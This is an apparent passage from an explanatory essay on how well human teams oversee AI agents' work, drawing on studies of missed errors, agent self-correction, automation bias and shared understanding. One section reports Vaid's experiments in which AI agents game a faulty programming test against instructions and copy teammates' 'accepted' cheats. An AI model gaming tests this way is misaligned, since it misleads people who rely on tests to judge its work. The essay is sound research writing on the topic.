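In 6 of the 43 misses, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the error. In another 5, their checks produced evidence of the error, but they misread it. In the last 4, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

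Two-thirds of the misses happened before the participant had tested any risk specific to the task. At each later step, between 86% and 88% of the participants who had got that far went on to the next. According to an error management study from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, correcting an error should present few problems once a flight crew has detected it and understands its situation again. But participants here who had recognised the error still failed to fix it in 4 of 30 cases.

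A good check started from a specific way the work could be wrong. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried it, and saw it fail. Another ran the tests and the required checks, saw both pass, and assumed the code was right. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A charge followed by an equal refund exposed the error because the total should have been zero but wasn't. Testing a cancelled charge, though also relevant to billing, couldn't expose it.

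An analyst checking the customer list might look for duplicates the agent missed, such as a Jon Smith and a John Smith at one address. That check is sensible, but it would not reveal the agent's error, which was to delete too many records. A better test would be to merge a tiny file containing two David Smiths at different addresses and see whether both remain. Even then, the analyst could decide that the two records were for one David Smith who had moved house. She could also restore David Smith but leave out the other 299 customers.

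These figures depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants fixed 9 of 12 billing errors but only 1 of 12 in a task where the agent wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The coding also involved some judgement, as two coders agreed on 75% of the sample they both labelled. Participants worked alone, so the study could not measure how often someone notices an error and doesn't tell a colleague.

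### Feeling thorough and being right

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading code, running tests and asking questions. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted error.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the errors. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in their final solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing a person with themselves, because people use such scales differently and one person's 4 may reflect less checking than another's 3. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

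Activity was not a reliable guide either. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent fixing. They went without typing for 62% of the task when they fixed the error, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements.

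Participants fixed 27.8% of errors in the first round and 51.4% in the second, although they made an extra check in about 92% of cases in both. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions did, and one participant said they suspected a trap because of an unexpected failure. The clearest change was in recognising errors, which participants did in 11 of the 15 cases with revealing evidence in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues also think people aimed their checks better, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not statistically significant. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

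Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the extra alertness prompted by a visible failure may fade after a single success, but those 11 cases came from only six people.

There are other reasons for doubt. Participants did about equally well whether the silent error came before or after the visible failure within a round (39% and 40%). This comparison is itself blurred, because by the second round everyone had already met a visible failure. Fading should also return people to their usual catch rate, and 1 in 11 is far below it, so chance or the choice of tasks probably accounts for part of the drop. (The counts of 12 and 1 also add up to 13 fixes, whereas 40% of 35 is 14.)

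### How a team can challenge less and judge better

A team might miss errors because it can't tell faulty work from sound work, or because it needs to be very sure before it speaks up. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. The thesis *Team Error in Air Traffic Control* describes the theory as a well-proven approach in research on inspection and vigilance. It treats a person as a detector of signals against background noise, who can raise false alarms or dismiss real signals as false alarms.

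Suppose that every piece of the agent's work arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty work arouses more on average, but the two overlap, since sound work can look odd and faulty work can look fine. The team issues a challenge whenever its suspicion passes a threshold. Its hit rate is the share of faulty outputs it challenges, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it challenges. Its sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by faulty work and by sound work, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both cases, then

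d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.20) is −0.84.

Imagine two teams that each review 100 outputs, of which 10 are faulty.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs challenged (of 10) | 8 | 5 |
| Sound outputs challenged (of 90) | 18 | 2 |
| Total challenges | 26 | 7 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
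| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.7 | 0 + 2.0 = 2.0 |

*Two invented teams reviewing the same number of outputs.*

Team B is better than Team A at telling faulty work from sound work, but it misses five errors while Team A misses two, because it waits until it is more certain before challenging an output. The model predicts that Team B would catch nearly nine of the ten errors if it lowered its threshold until it also challenged 18 sound outputs. So a team that makes fewer challenges after an agent joins may have a stricter threshold, with judgement as good as before or better.

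The right threshold for making a challenge depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Team A catches three more errors than Team B but makes 16 more needless challenges. Team A's threshold is better if missing an error does more harm than about five needless challenges.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people have doubts but hold back, making challenges welcome may help. If they have no evidence that distinguishes good work from bad, more suspicion will mostly make them question sound work as well. Most of the misses in the programming study look like the second problem, because people hadn't produced any evidence bearing on the error. However, Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants suspected errors in the correct solutions, so d′ can't be calculated for those participants.

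Estimates from a few errors are also unreliable. If Team B had caught one more faulty output, its d′ would have risen from 2.0 to about 2.3. A company that wanted to rank these teams would need data on far more than ten errors.

### Why people miss more of the rare errors

A better agent makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. When almost all the work is sound, an output that looks suspicious is more likely to be a false alarm. A team can reasonably demand stronger evidence before it stops the work, but it will then let through some real errors that it would have caught under the old standard.

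Suppose a team has a d′ of 2.0 and that missing an error is nine times as bad as making a needless challenge. If 10% of outputs are faulty, the threshold with the lowest expected loss catches 84% of the errors and challenges 16% of the sound outputs. If the agent improves until only 1% are faulty, the best threshold catches 42% of the errors and challenges about 1.4% of the sound outputs. The team's catch rate has halved, although it is as good as before at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Fewer errors would still reach the client, about 6 in every 1,000 outputs instead of 16.

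People seldom calculate a threshold, but their own accounts suggest they move in the same direction. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users before their experiment, and one described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People who rarely see errors may also get worse at recognising them, which would lower their sensitivity.

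Experiments with many planted errors may therefore make people look more vigilant than they are at work. In the programming study, two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions were faulty. If an agent were wrong only once in a hundred tasks, people would probably fix fewer than 39% of errors as hard to spot as these.

### Agents that catch their own errors

People would have fewer errors to catch if agents caught them first. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record of this. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents for more than 50 hours, over three sessions, at a laboratory that produces intense X-ray beams, to map how tiny crystals pack together in thin films. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and delegated work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed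 the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results.

The system kept every message, and an AI auditor later reconstructed who had done what. Two separate passes through the messages identified corrections, meaning contributions that showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. For each correction, the auditor looked for the message that introduced the error, the one that first caught it and the one that reported a fix. It kept a link between messages only if two of three AI verifiers agreed on it. A human annotator examined 21 of the reconstructed corrections and accepted 18. Two models from a different company examined all 392 and accepted 84% and 79%.

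| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught by whoever made it | Caught by another agent | Caught by the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 75 | 27 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 80 | 26 |
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Not identified | 36 | – | 34 | 2 |

*Errors that someone caught in the three X-ray sessions, added together. The scientist's own two catches are in the third column.*

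Agents caught 282 (84%) of the 335 errors they had introduced. They also caught most of the scientist's errors, which included a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The scientist reported only one fix in all three sessions. Many of the errors were small, and 37% of the corrections required no repair because someone had only misread a result or misstated a setting.

The scientist caught fewer errors, but some were ones the agents had missed. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the system had this setting but didn't check its effect. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent found the fault in the program. Luthra and colleagues suggest that agents often diagnose problems through code and logs, while a person can judge whether the results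 make physical sense. An agent that checked the customer list in the same way might confirm that no name appeared twice without recognizing that this was the problem.

The audit covers only errors that somebody noticed, so the 84% is not a hit rate. If the scientist and all the agents had overlooked another 400 errors, the record would look the same. The study also involved only one instrument and one scientist, who may have been more or less watchful than most.

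### Cheating that spreads after someone accepts it

Agents that read one another's work can also copy its flaws. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. They worked on programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer for that test.

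Bell and Kozlowski treat errors as unintended, so a cheat like this is strictly a violation rather than an error. But it affects a person who relies on the tests much as a silent error would.

In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it held a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the other OpenAI models in the experiments also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The danger depends heavily on which model a team uses, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

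Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the code stayed in the record where other agents could find it. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

Warnings worked better. When the record showed an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest agent also named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Because the experimenter decided whether a challenge took place, this is stronger evidence for the third premise than a study that only observes who speaks up. However, all the speakers and listeners were AI agents, and people may respond differently.

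The warning also worked less well if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% without it. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. If office agents behave similarly, the analysts' question about name matching would help most before anyone approves the merged list and other agents start using it as a model.

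Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in offices. The cheating also didn't always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record.

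Adding more agents as checkers may therefore help less than expected. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, only 4% will get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing. A second agent that also treats a shared name as proof of a duplicate would approve the customer list. An analyst who looked up the deleted customers' recent orders, which the first agent had ignored, would soon find two David Smiths whose orders went to different addresses.

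## Who feels responsible for an AI teammate's errors

A second checker also adds nothing if each checker leaves the job to the other. One analyst may skip the deleted rows because she thinks her colleague will check them, while he assumes she will, and both may feel that the merge was the agent's job anyway. This can happen even on a team with plenty of confusion and disagreement, so it is a different cause of weaker scrutiny from the one in the four-premise argument.

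### Leaving the check to someone else

Diffusion of responsibility means people feel less obliged to act because others could act instead. Social loafing means people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone, especially when nobody can tell who did what. Over-trust means believing the agent's work is better than it is.

An analyst who over-trusts the agent thinks the list is right, so she doesn't check it. If her responsibility is diffused, she may doubt the list but leave it to her colleague to say so, as the first officer at Burbank assumed that the captain was already correcting the approach. If she is loafing, she only skims the list, because her reply in the chat is "looks good" whether or not she checked carefully. Telling her how often the agent is wrong should reduce over-trust but may do little about diffused responsibility or loafing.

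Some people complain that colleagues leave the checking to them. In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI output that the sender hadn't reviewed or edited. One said that a polished but unverified draft "moves the work of catching errors onto me" without warning. Another resented being asked in a note to verify the content, and compared it to subcontracting. These respondents knew that they had to do the checking. The survey is less informative about recipients who wrongly assume that the sender has checked, because they have nothing to complain about until the error surfaces.

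Workers can skip a check without being lazy or biased. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. The choice that suits the worker may not suit the institution. For example, when the agent gets 30% of merges wrong, checking one by redoing it by hand costs $200 of an analyst's time and saves the retailer $288 on average. An analyst who counts the full $200 but feels responsible for only half the loss would value the saving at $144 and skip the check.

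People are less likely to skip a cheap check when they feel less responsible for errors. If the agent botches 5% of merges, comparing ten deleted rows costs $4 and saves $54 on average, so an analyst should still do it even if she feels answerable for only 8% of the loss.

### The same drafts under three labels

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check work differently when they think an AI employee produced it. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check.

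Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents in which the researchers had planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told another that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same across the three groups.

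The figures below are from the paper's March 2026 draft, which is marked preliminary. A later version came out in July, and a blog post about that version by Heil (2026), also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports nearly the same results.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change for AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: change for AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
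| Review accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 48 | 0 | 44 | −7 |
| Errors caught | 41% | 0 | 37% | −7 |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +3 | 50% | +22 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 | 51% | −9 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 | 19% | +8 |

*Effect of describing the drafter as an AI employee instead of an AI tool. Changes are in points.*

Across all managers, the AI-employee label did not significantly change any main outcome. Large changes appeared only among managers whose firms already had AI agents on their org charts. With the label, these managers caught fewer errors, asked for more help and put more of the blame on the AI.

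Public summaries disagree slightly about the size of the drop. Wiles and colleagues describe it as 16%, which is the fall in F1, from 0.44 by 0.069. F1 combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that were real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers co-wrote the paper, reports an 18% drop in errors found. It doesn't explain the figure, which probably refers to recall alone. Recall fell by 7.1 points, which is 19% of the 37% in the table, or 18% of the roughly 39% that the draft's regression implies. Heil gives 17% for the newer version. More seriously, BCG's summary attributes the drop to a study of more than 1,200 managers without mentioning that it occurred only in a subgroup.

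### What the subgroup result can support

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but the public entry, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), doesn't mention organisation charts. It lists the outcomes and the three characteristics used to balance the groups: field, how often managers review other people's work, and whether they use AI daily. The full analysis plan isn't public. According to Heil, the researchers had not registered the split by organisation chart as the primary one.

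A sample can be divided in many ways, and some divisions will show a difference by chance. Wiles and colleagues also divided managers by AI use, industry and firm size, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern. That makes it less likely that the chart is only a proxy for one of these factors, but it also adds comparisons, any of which could have shown a difference by chance.

The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with agents on their charts, there were only a little over 60 for each label. The evidence that the label had a different effect in these firms is strongest for review requests (p is about .004, going by the draft's standard errors), weaker for accuracy (.03) and weakest for the manager's own share of responsibility (.06).

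Even if the difference is real, the chart may not cause it. Firms with agents on their charts were larger, and their managers were more junior. These managers were also more likely to say that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% compared with 59%). The descriptions of the drafter also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in firms with agents on their charts caught no fewer errors in his drafts.

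The result is a good reason to run a new experiment that recruits mainly from such firms, with this comparison planned in advance. It is too weak to justify a general warning to companies that calling an agent an employee will make their managers miss errors.

### Too much trust or too little responsibility

Wiles thinks the managers felt that checking was already someone else's job, rather than simply trusting ALEX-3 more. "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Over-trust should have made managers more confident about signing off and less inclined to ask for another review. Their confidence did not rise, and in the subgroup their requests for review went up.

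A more charitable reading is that some managers asked for further review because they knew they had checked badly, since they made the request after finishing their own review. The experiment rewarded this honesty by giving managers who asked three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and taking three away if they had caught more. Wiles also suggests in the interview that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee, which sounds a lot like over-trust.

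The shift in blame is the most direct evidence about responsibility, but also the least statistically certain. It fits what some managers say about their own workplaces. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an organisation with an agent named Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Managers can assign responsibility to an AI system, but the company can't discipline it or withhold a bonus, so a person still has to answer for the error. Wiles and colleagues call this problem an accountability wedge.

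### A second person in the cockpit

Long before companies had AI employees, aviation researchers tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, the habit of relying on automated cues instead of checking carefully. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem that the automation didn't flag, and commission errors, in which they follow an automated instruction despite contradictory information. The analysts' failure to notice the 300 missing customers is closer to an omission error, because nothing flagged a problem.

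In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that crews were just as likely to make omission errors and commission errors. Two people who checked independently should have done better. The equal error rates could mean either that crew members relied on each other or that they relied on the automation in the same way and missed the same things. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

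*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, extended the work to professional aircrews and found that automation bias persisted with two people in the cockpit. Neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information reduced it.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer errors among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Perhaps imposing accountability made little difference because most pilots already took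 responsibility for the flight. Careful pilots may also be more likely both to check and to feel accountable, in which case making pilots feel more accountable wouldn't necessarily make them check more.

### Why better agents make responsibility harder to enforce

In Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, professional recruiters with a better AI put less effort into assessing job applications, and assessed them less accurately, than recruiters with a worse AI. The result is an early warning that better AI can make people less careful. The AI systems used are now several generations out of date, so the experiment is better evidence about human effort than about how well people would do with a current agent.

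Companies could pay people to keep checking. But Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to ensure consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm might then sensibly choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the retailer pays an analyst a bonus whenever a mailing goes out without an error. Checking a merge by comparing ten deleted rows costs her $4 of effort. If the agent gets 5% of merges wrong and her check catches 90% of those, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 4.5 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $89 to justify the effort. If the agent improves until it gets only 0.5% wrong, the bonus must be at least $889. The retailer would then pay $889 after almost every mailing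 for a check that saves about $5.

Paying the analyst $89 for each error she catches would be much cheaper, costing the retailer an average of $4 per merge at the 5% error rate. But she would then have a reason to hope that the agent doesn't improve. Wharton advises companies to reward oversight explicitly because professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The pilots who felt accountable are some evidence that norms can help, but they were flying simulated flights in which the researchers had arranged for the automation to go wrong.

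### When extra review makes up for a weaker first check

The managers who caught fewer errors also asked for more help, so the final documents might have been just as good. In firms with AI agents on their org charts, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice about further review, given how many errors they had caught, from about 51% to 68%. This result, from the study's draft, is evidence against the claim on Insights@Questrom, a Boston University business school site, that the study found more "unnecessary escalation".

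Whether the extra review would have been enough depends on how good it was. Imagine 100 errors spread across the documents in these firms. With the AI-tool label, managers catch 37 and half of them ask for a second review. With the AI-employee label, they catch 30 and 72% ask. If requests are spread evenly and second reviewers catch 37% of the errors that reach them, the totals are:

AI tool: 37 + (63 × .50 × .37) ≈ 49

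AI employee: 30 + (70 × .72 × .37) ≈ 49

A second reviewer who is as good as the managers in the AI-tool group would therefore be just enough to make up the difference, but this would take 22 more reviews for every 100 managers. If second reviewers catch only 20% of the remaining errors, the AI-employee group stays behind, with 40 errors caught compared with 43. If they catch 60%, the AI-employee group moves ahead, with 60 compared with 56. The experiment doesn't show which rate is realistic because, as Heil notes, the researchers did not observe any later review or the final quality of the work. Errors that one manager has missed are probably harder to find than average, which would lower the second reviewer's catch rate. Requesting second reviews where the first reviews were worst would help.

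The second reviewer also has to check the work properly, and the aircrew experiments are a reason not to assume that this will happen. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who is accountable for its work, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and using further review to supplement careful checking, not replace it.

The second reviewer also needs to know what the first one checked. If an analyst passes on the merged list with "please check", her colleague may just look at the row total again. If she writes "I've checked the total but not the deleted rows", he knows to start with the deleted rows.

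## Whether the team still understands its own work

A colleague who learns that nobody has checked the deleted rows knows where to start checking, but he and the analyst who sent him the list may not know what rule the agent used to delete them. The fourth premise of the argument is that questions and challenges build this kind of understanding, which people need to catch later errors. If so, a team that asks fewer questions should gradually understand less of its own work.

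Shared understanding means that team members have correct and compatible beliefs about the task, the work done and the reasons for it. They need not all know the same things, so one analyst may know the database and the other the postal rules.

### How people find out what they both know

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term common ground for people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. If both analysts know that some customers share a name, but each thinks the other doesn't, that knowledge isn't mutual, so it isn't yet part of their common ground.

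People add to common ground through a process called grounding, in which one person presents an utterance and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that he hadn't succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it.

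A lack of objections is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan point out that if speakers looked only for signs of trouble, they would often accept information with little justification. People also look for positive evidence, such as a nod, continued attention or a relevant reply, and some of these reveal more than others. If the agent reports "duplicates removed" and an analyst types "great", she shows only that she thinks she has understood. A reply like "so both David Smiths are still in there?" would show how she interpreted the message, so anyone who knows better could correct her.

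Like Dillenbourg, Clark and Brennan think partners settle for an understanding "sufficient for current purposes". They add that partners try to reach it with as little joint effort as possible. A conversation that is good enough for this month's mailing can therefore leave the analysts unprepared to catch an error in next month's file.

### Three meanings of "duplicates removed"

Suppose both analysts start using the agent's phrase. One believes the agent compared names and addresses, while the other believes it removed only exact copies of a row. In fact, the agent kept one row for each name.

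| Rows in the two lists | What the agent did | What the first analyst believes | What the second analyst believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Lopez twice, with every detail the same | Kept one | Kept one | Kept one |
| Ben Okoro twice, at one address but with different phone numbers | Kept one | Kept one | Kept both |
| David Smith twice, at different addresses | Kept one | Kept both | Kept both |

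*Three accounts of the same merge, all described as "duplicates removed".*

Clark and Schaefer (1989) note in *Contributing to Discourse* that people in a conversation each make their own assumptions about what is common ground, and that these usually differ a little. If the analysts only discuss rows like Ana Lopez's, they won't discover that they disagree, or that this small difference hides the loss of 300 customers.

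The analysts' accounts of the merge are neither compatible nor correct. But everyone on the team uses the same words, the analysts agree that the list is ready, and each would probably say that the other understands them, all of which is easy to mistake for shared understanding. Even if both analysts wrongly believed that the agent had compared addresses, and so understood each other, the same 300 people would be missing.

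Researchers have several names for the knowledge teammates share. *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving* (Roschelle and Teasley, 1995) describes a joint problem space, the picture of a problem that partners build as they talk, including possible actions, solutions and relevant knowledge. A shared mental model also covers the team itself. According to *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' 1993 synthesis of early work on the idea included the task's goals, procedures and constraints, and the team's roles, norms and expertise. Practised crews depend on such models to coordinate implicitly.

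Teammates also need to know who knows what, which the psychologist Wegner called transactive memory. With it, they don't all need to know the same things. One analyst who knows the matching rule can catch the error for the whole team if she speaks up, and her colleague only needs to know to ask her. The agent could answer too, since anyone can ask it how it matched the rows. But an analyst who believes she already knows the answer has no reason to ask.

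### How an AI's language spreads between people

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) ran two randomised experiments on whether an AI's language carries over into talk between people. They call AI a "social forcefield" because they think it influences how people deal with each other as well as with the AI.

In one experiment, 97 people, most of them students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. The researchers instructed it to sound warm with some participants and formal with others. Each participant then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The researchers counted the words in each utterance that also appeared in that person's ChatGPT session. Anyone discussing complaints is likely to say "response" and "please", so the researchers also measured the same utterance's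 overlap with a session from the other version and compared the two.

On average, people's utterances contained 3.00 words from their own session and 2.79 from the comparison session (p = .02), a small difference of about one extra word in every five utterances. The paper puts it at roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Before and after using ChatGPT, participants also wrote down what strategies a customer service team should adopt. Among people who had used the same version, the later answers were not significantly more alike than expected by chance (p = .44). The answers were short, so the test could have missed a modest effect, but there is no clear evidence that the AI's style changed how people thought the job should be done.

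The other experiment put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes on a video call to work out what pattern brought on each curse in a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An AI "Puzzle Master" played a recorded clue every five to seven minutes and couldn't answer questions. The researchers varied whether its clues were helpful and whether its voice sounded human or robotic, with five teams for each combination.

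After a clue, teams used the assistant's name for the curse in question about 6 percentage points more often on average. Two of the teams show that adopting the assistant's words is a poor measure of understanding. One team, which had an unhelpful assistant with a human voice, called the stones "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes, then heard the assistant say "gems" and used that word for all of the next eight mentions. The clue had only confused them, and they never finished the puzzle. The other team, which had a helpful assistant with a robotic voice, kept saying "heartbreak" or "heart" for a curse that the assistant called "quadruple bypass". One member had explained that the names meant the same thing, so the team could follow the assistant without adopting its language.

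Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even when its clues were bad and they trusted it less. This may matter more for oversight than vocabulary does. If an agent reports the row total and the column formats, the analysts will probably discuss those, and the deleted rows may never come up.

Riedl and colleagues measured shared mental models by asking people how far they agreed with six statements, such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks". A team counted as aligned if its members gave similar answers. Alignment was strongest in teams with an unhelpful robotic assistant and weakest in teams with an unhelpful human-sounding one. The researchers also treated pronouns as a sign of cohesion. People often said "we" when a human-sounding assistant was helpful, but rarely when it was unhelpful. Cohesion, like alignment, looked strongest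 with the unhelpful robot, perhaps because it was easier to unite against.

None of this shows that alignment improved understanding. Four people would be perfectly aligned if they all strongly denied that their team knew any strategies. The puzzle had right answers, so the researchers could have checked whether better-aligned teams solved more of it, but the paper reports no such comparison. The statistics for mental models also contain a mistake. F(3,65) = 5.5 implies a p-value of about .002, not the printed .041. The test appears to count people as separate cases too, although alignment is a property of a team and there were only 20 teams.

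Both experiments compared versions of an AI and had no group that worked without one. They show that an AI's manner and content can influence how people talk to each other, but not whether having an AI changes how much a team understands.

### Twelve researchers and 100 minutes

Everyone on a team in the puzzle experiment heard the same clues, but in many offices each person works with AI in a session that colleagues never see. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) watched three teams of four AI researchers work this way. Each team had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, from the idea to the writing, and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as it liked. A silent observer with each team logged its AI interactions and what people decided to do with the output.

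The observers logged 33 interactions. The team accepted the output once and modified it five times, and the other 27 have no recorded decision. Researchers may still have checked some of those 27 outputs, because observers could record only decisions the team made visibly, and may have been too busy to write some of those down. The log also has fewer than three interactions per researcher, so it probably missed a good deal of private use. But a careful private check does little for the team's shared understanding, because teammates can't tell whether it happened or what it covered.

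The participants' comments are more informative. Claude drafted one team's summary of its hypotheses, which was full of unexplained acronyms and hard for other members to follow. Another team reported sitting idle while it waited for the people choosing a dataset. On a third team, one member combined everyone's results "subjectively". All three said they struggled to take in what the AI produced, and one participant wrote that AI is a multiplier "for personal work, not team work". About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. When asked what they would change, all the teams wanted to do less of the work in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model.

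Every team used AI, so we can't separate the effect of private sessions from the effect of the deadline. Four people writing a paper in 100 minutes would struggle to follow one another's work even without private sessions. Nobody independently scored the papers, so we don't know whether the research suffered. Sankaran and Banerjee present the sprint as a source of hypotheses to test.

The sprint also fits the four-premise argument awkwardly, because these teams had plenty of waiting and confusion and their members still lost track of each other's work. If private sessions do weaken shared understanding, they can do so without making teamwork smoother.

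### A simulated team that learns and then forgets

Experiments that last less than two hours can't show how a team's knowledge changes over months. Figge, Anderson and Lewis explored this with a computer simulation that covers five years and tracks how individual knowledge, collective knowledge and the AI's knowledge affect one another.

*AI: Not Always a Team Player*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, reports that AI raised a simulated team's productivity to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was only three times the starting level. Collective knowledge started shrinking much sooner, after about five weeks. (The article says that collective knowledge dropped below collective forgetting, which compares an amount with a rate but presumably means that the team began to forget faster than it learned.) For nearly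 five months, therefore, the team produced more while its collective knowledge shrank, and a manager who watched only output would have had no warning.

In *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Anderson describes two mechanisms. With AI, people specialise so quickly that they stop understanding each other's work and lose track of who knows what. AI also takes over tasks that used to keep shared knowledge alive. The simulation assumes these mechanisms, informed by earlier work with software teams, and derives the rise, the fall and the timing from them. It shows what would happen if the mechanisms are real and about as strong as the researchers assumed, so it can't be evidence that they are.

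A much simpler invented model shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose the analysts' shared knowledge stands at 100 points. Each week they forget 2% of it and learn 2 points by talking through their work, so it stays at 100. Then an agent arrives, they talk less, and they learn only 1 point a week. After *n* weeks,

shared knowledge = 50 + 50 × 0.98ⁿ

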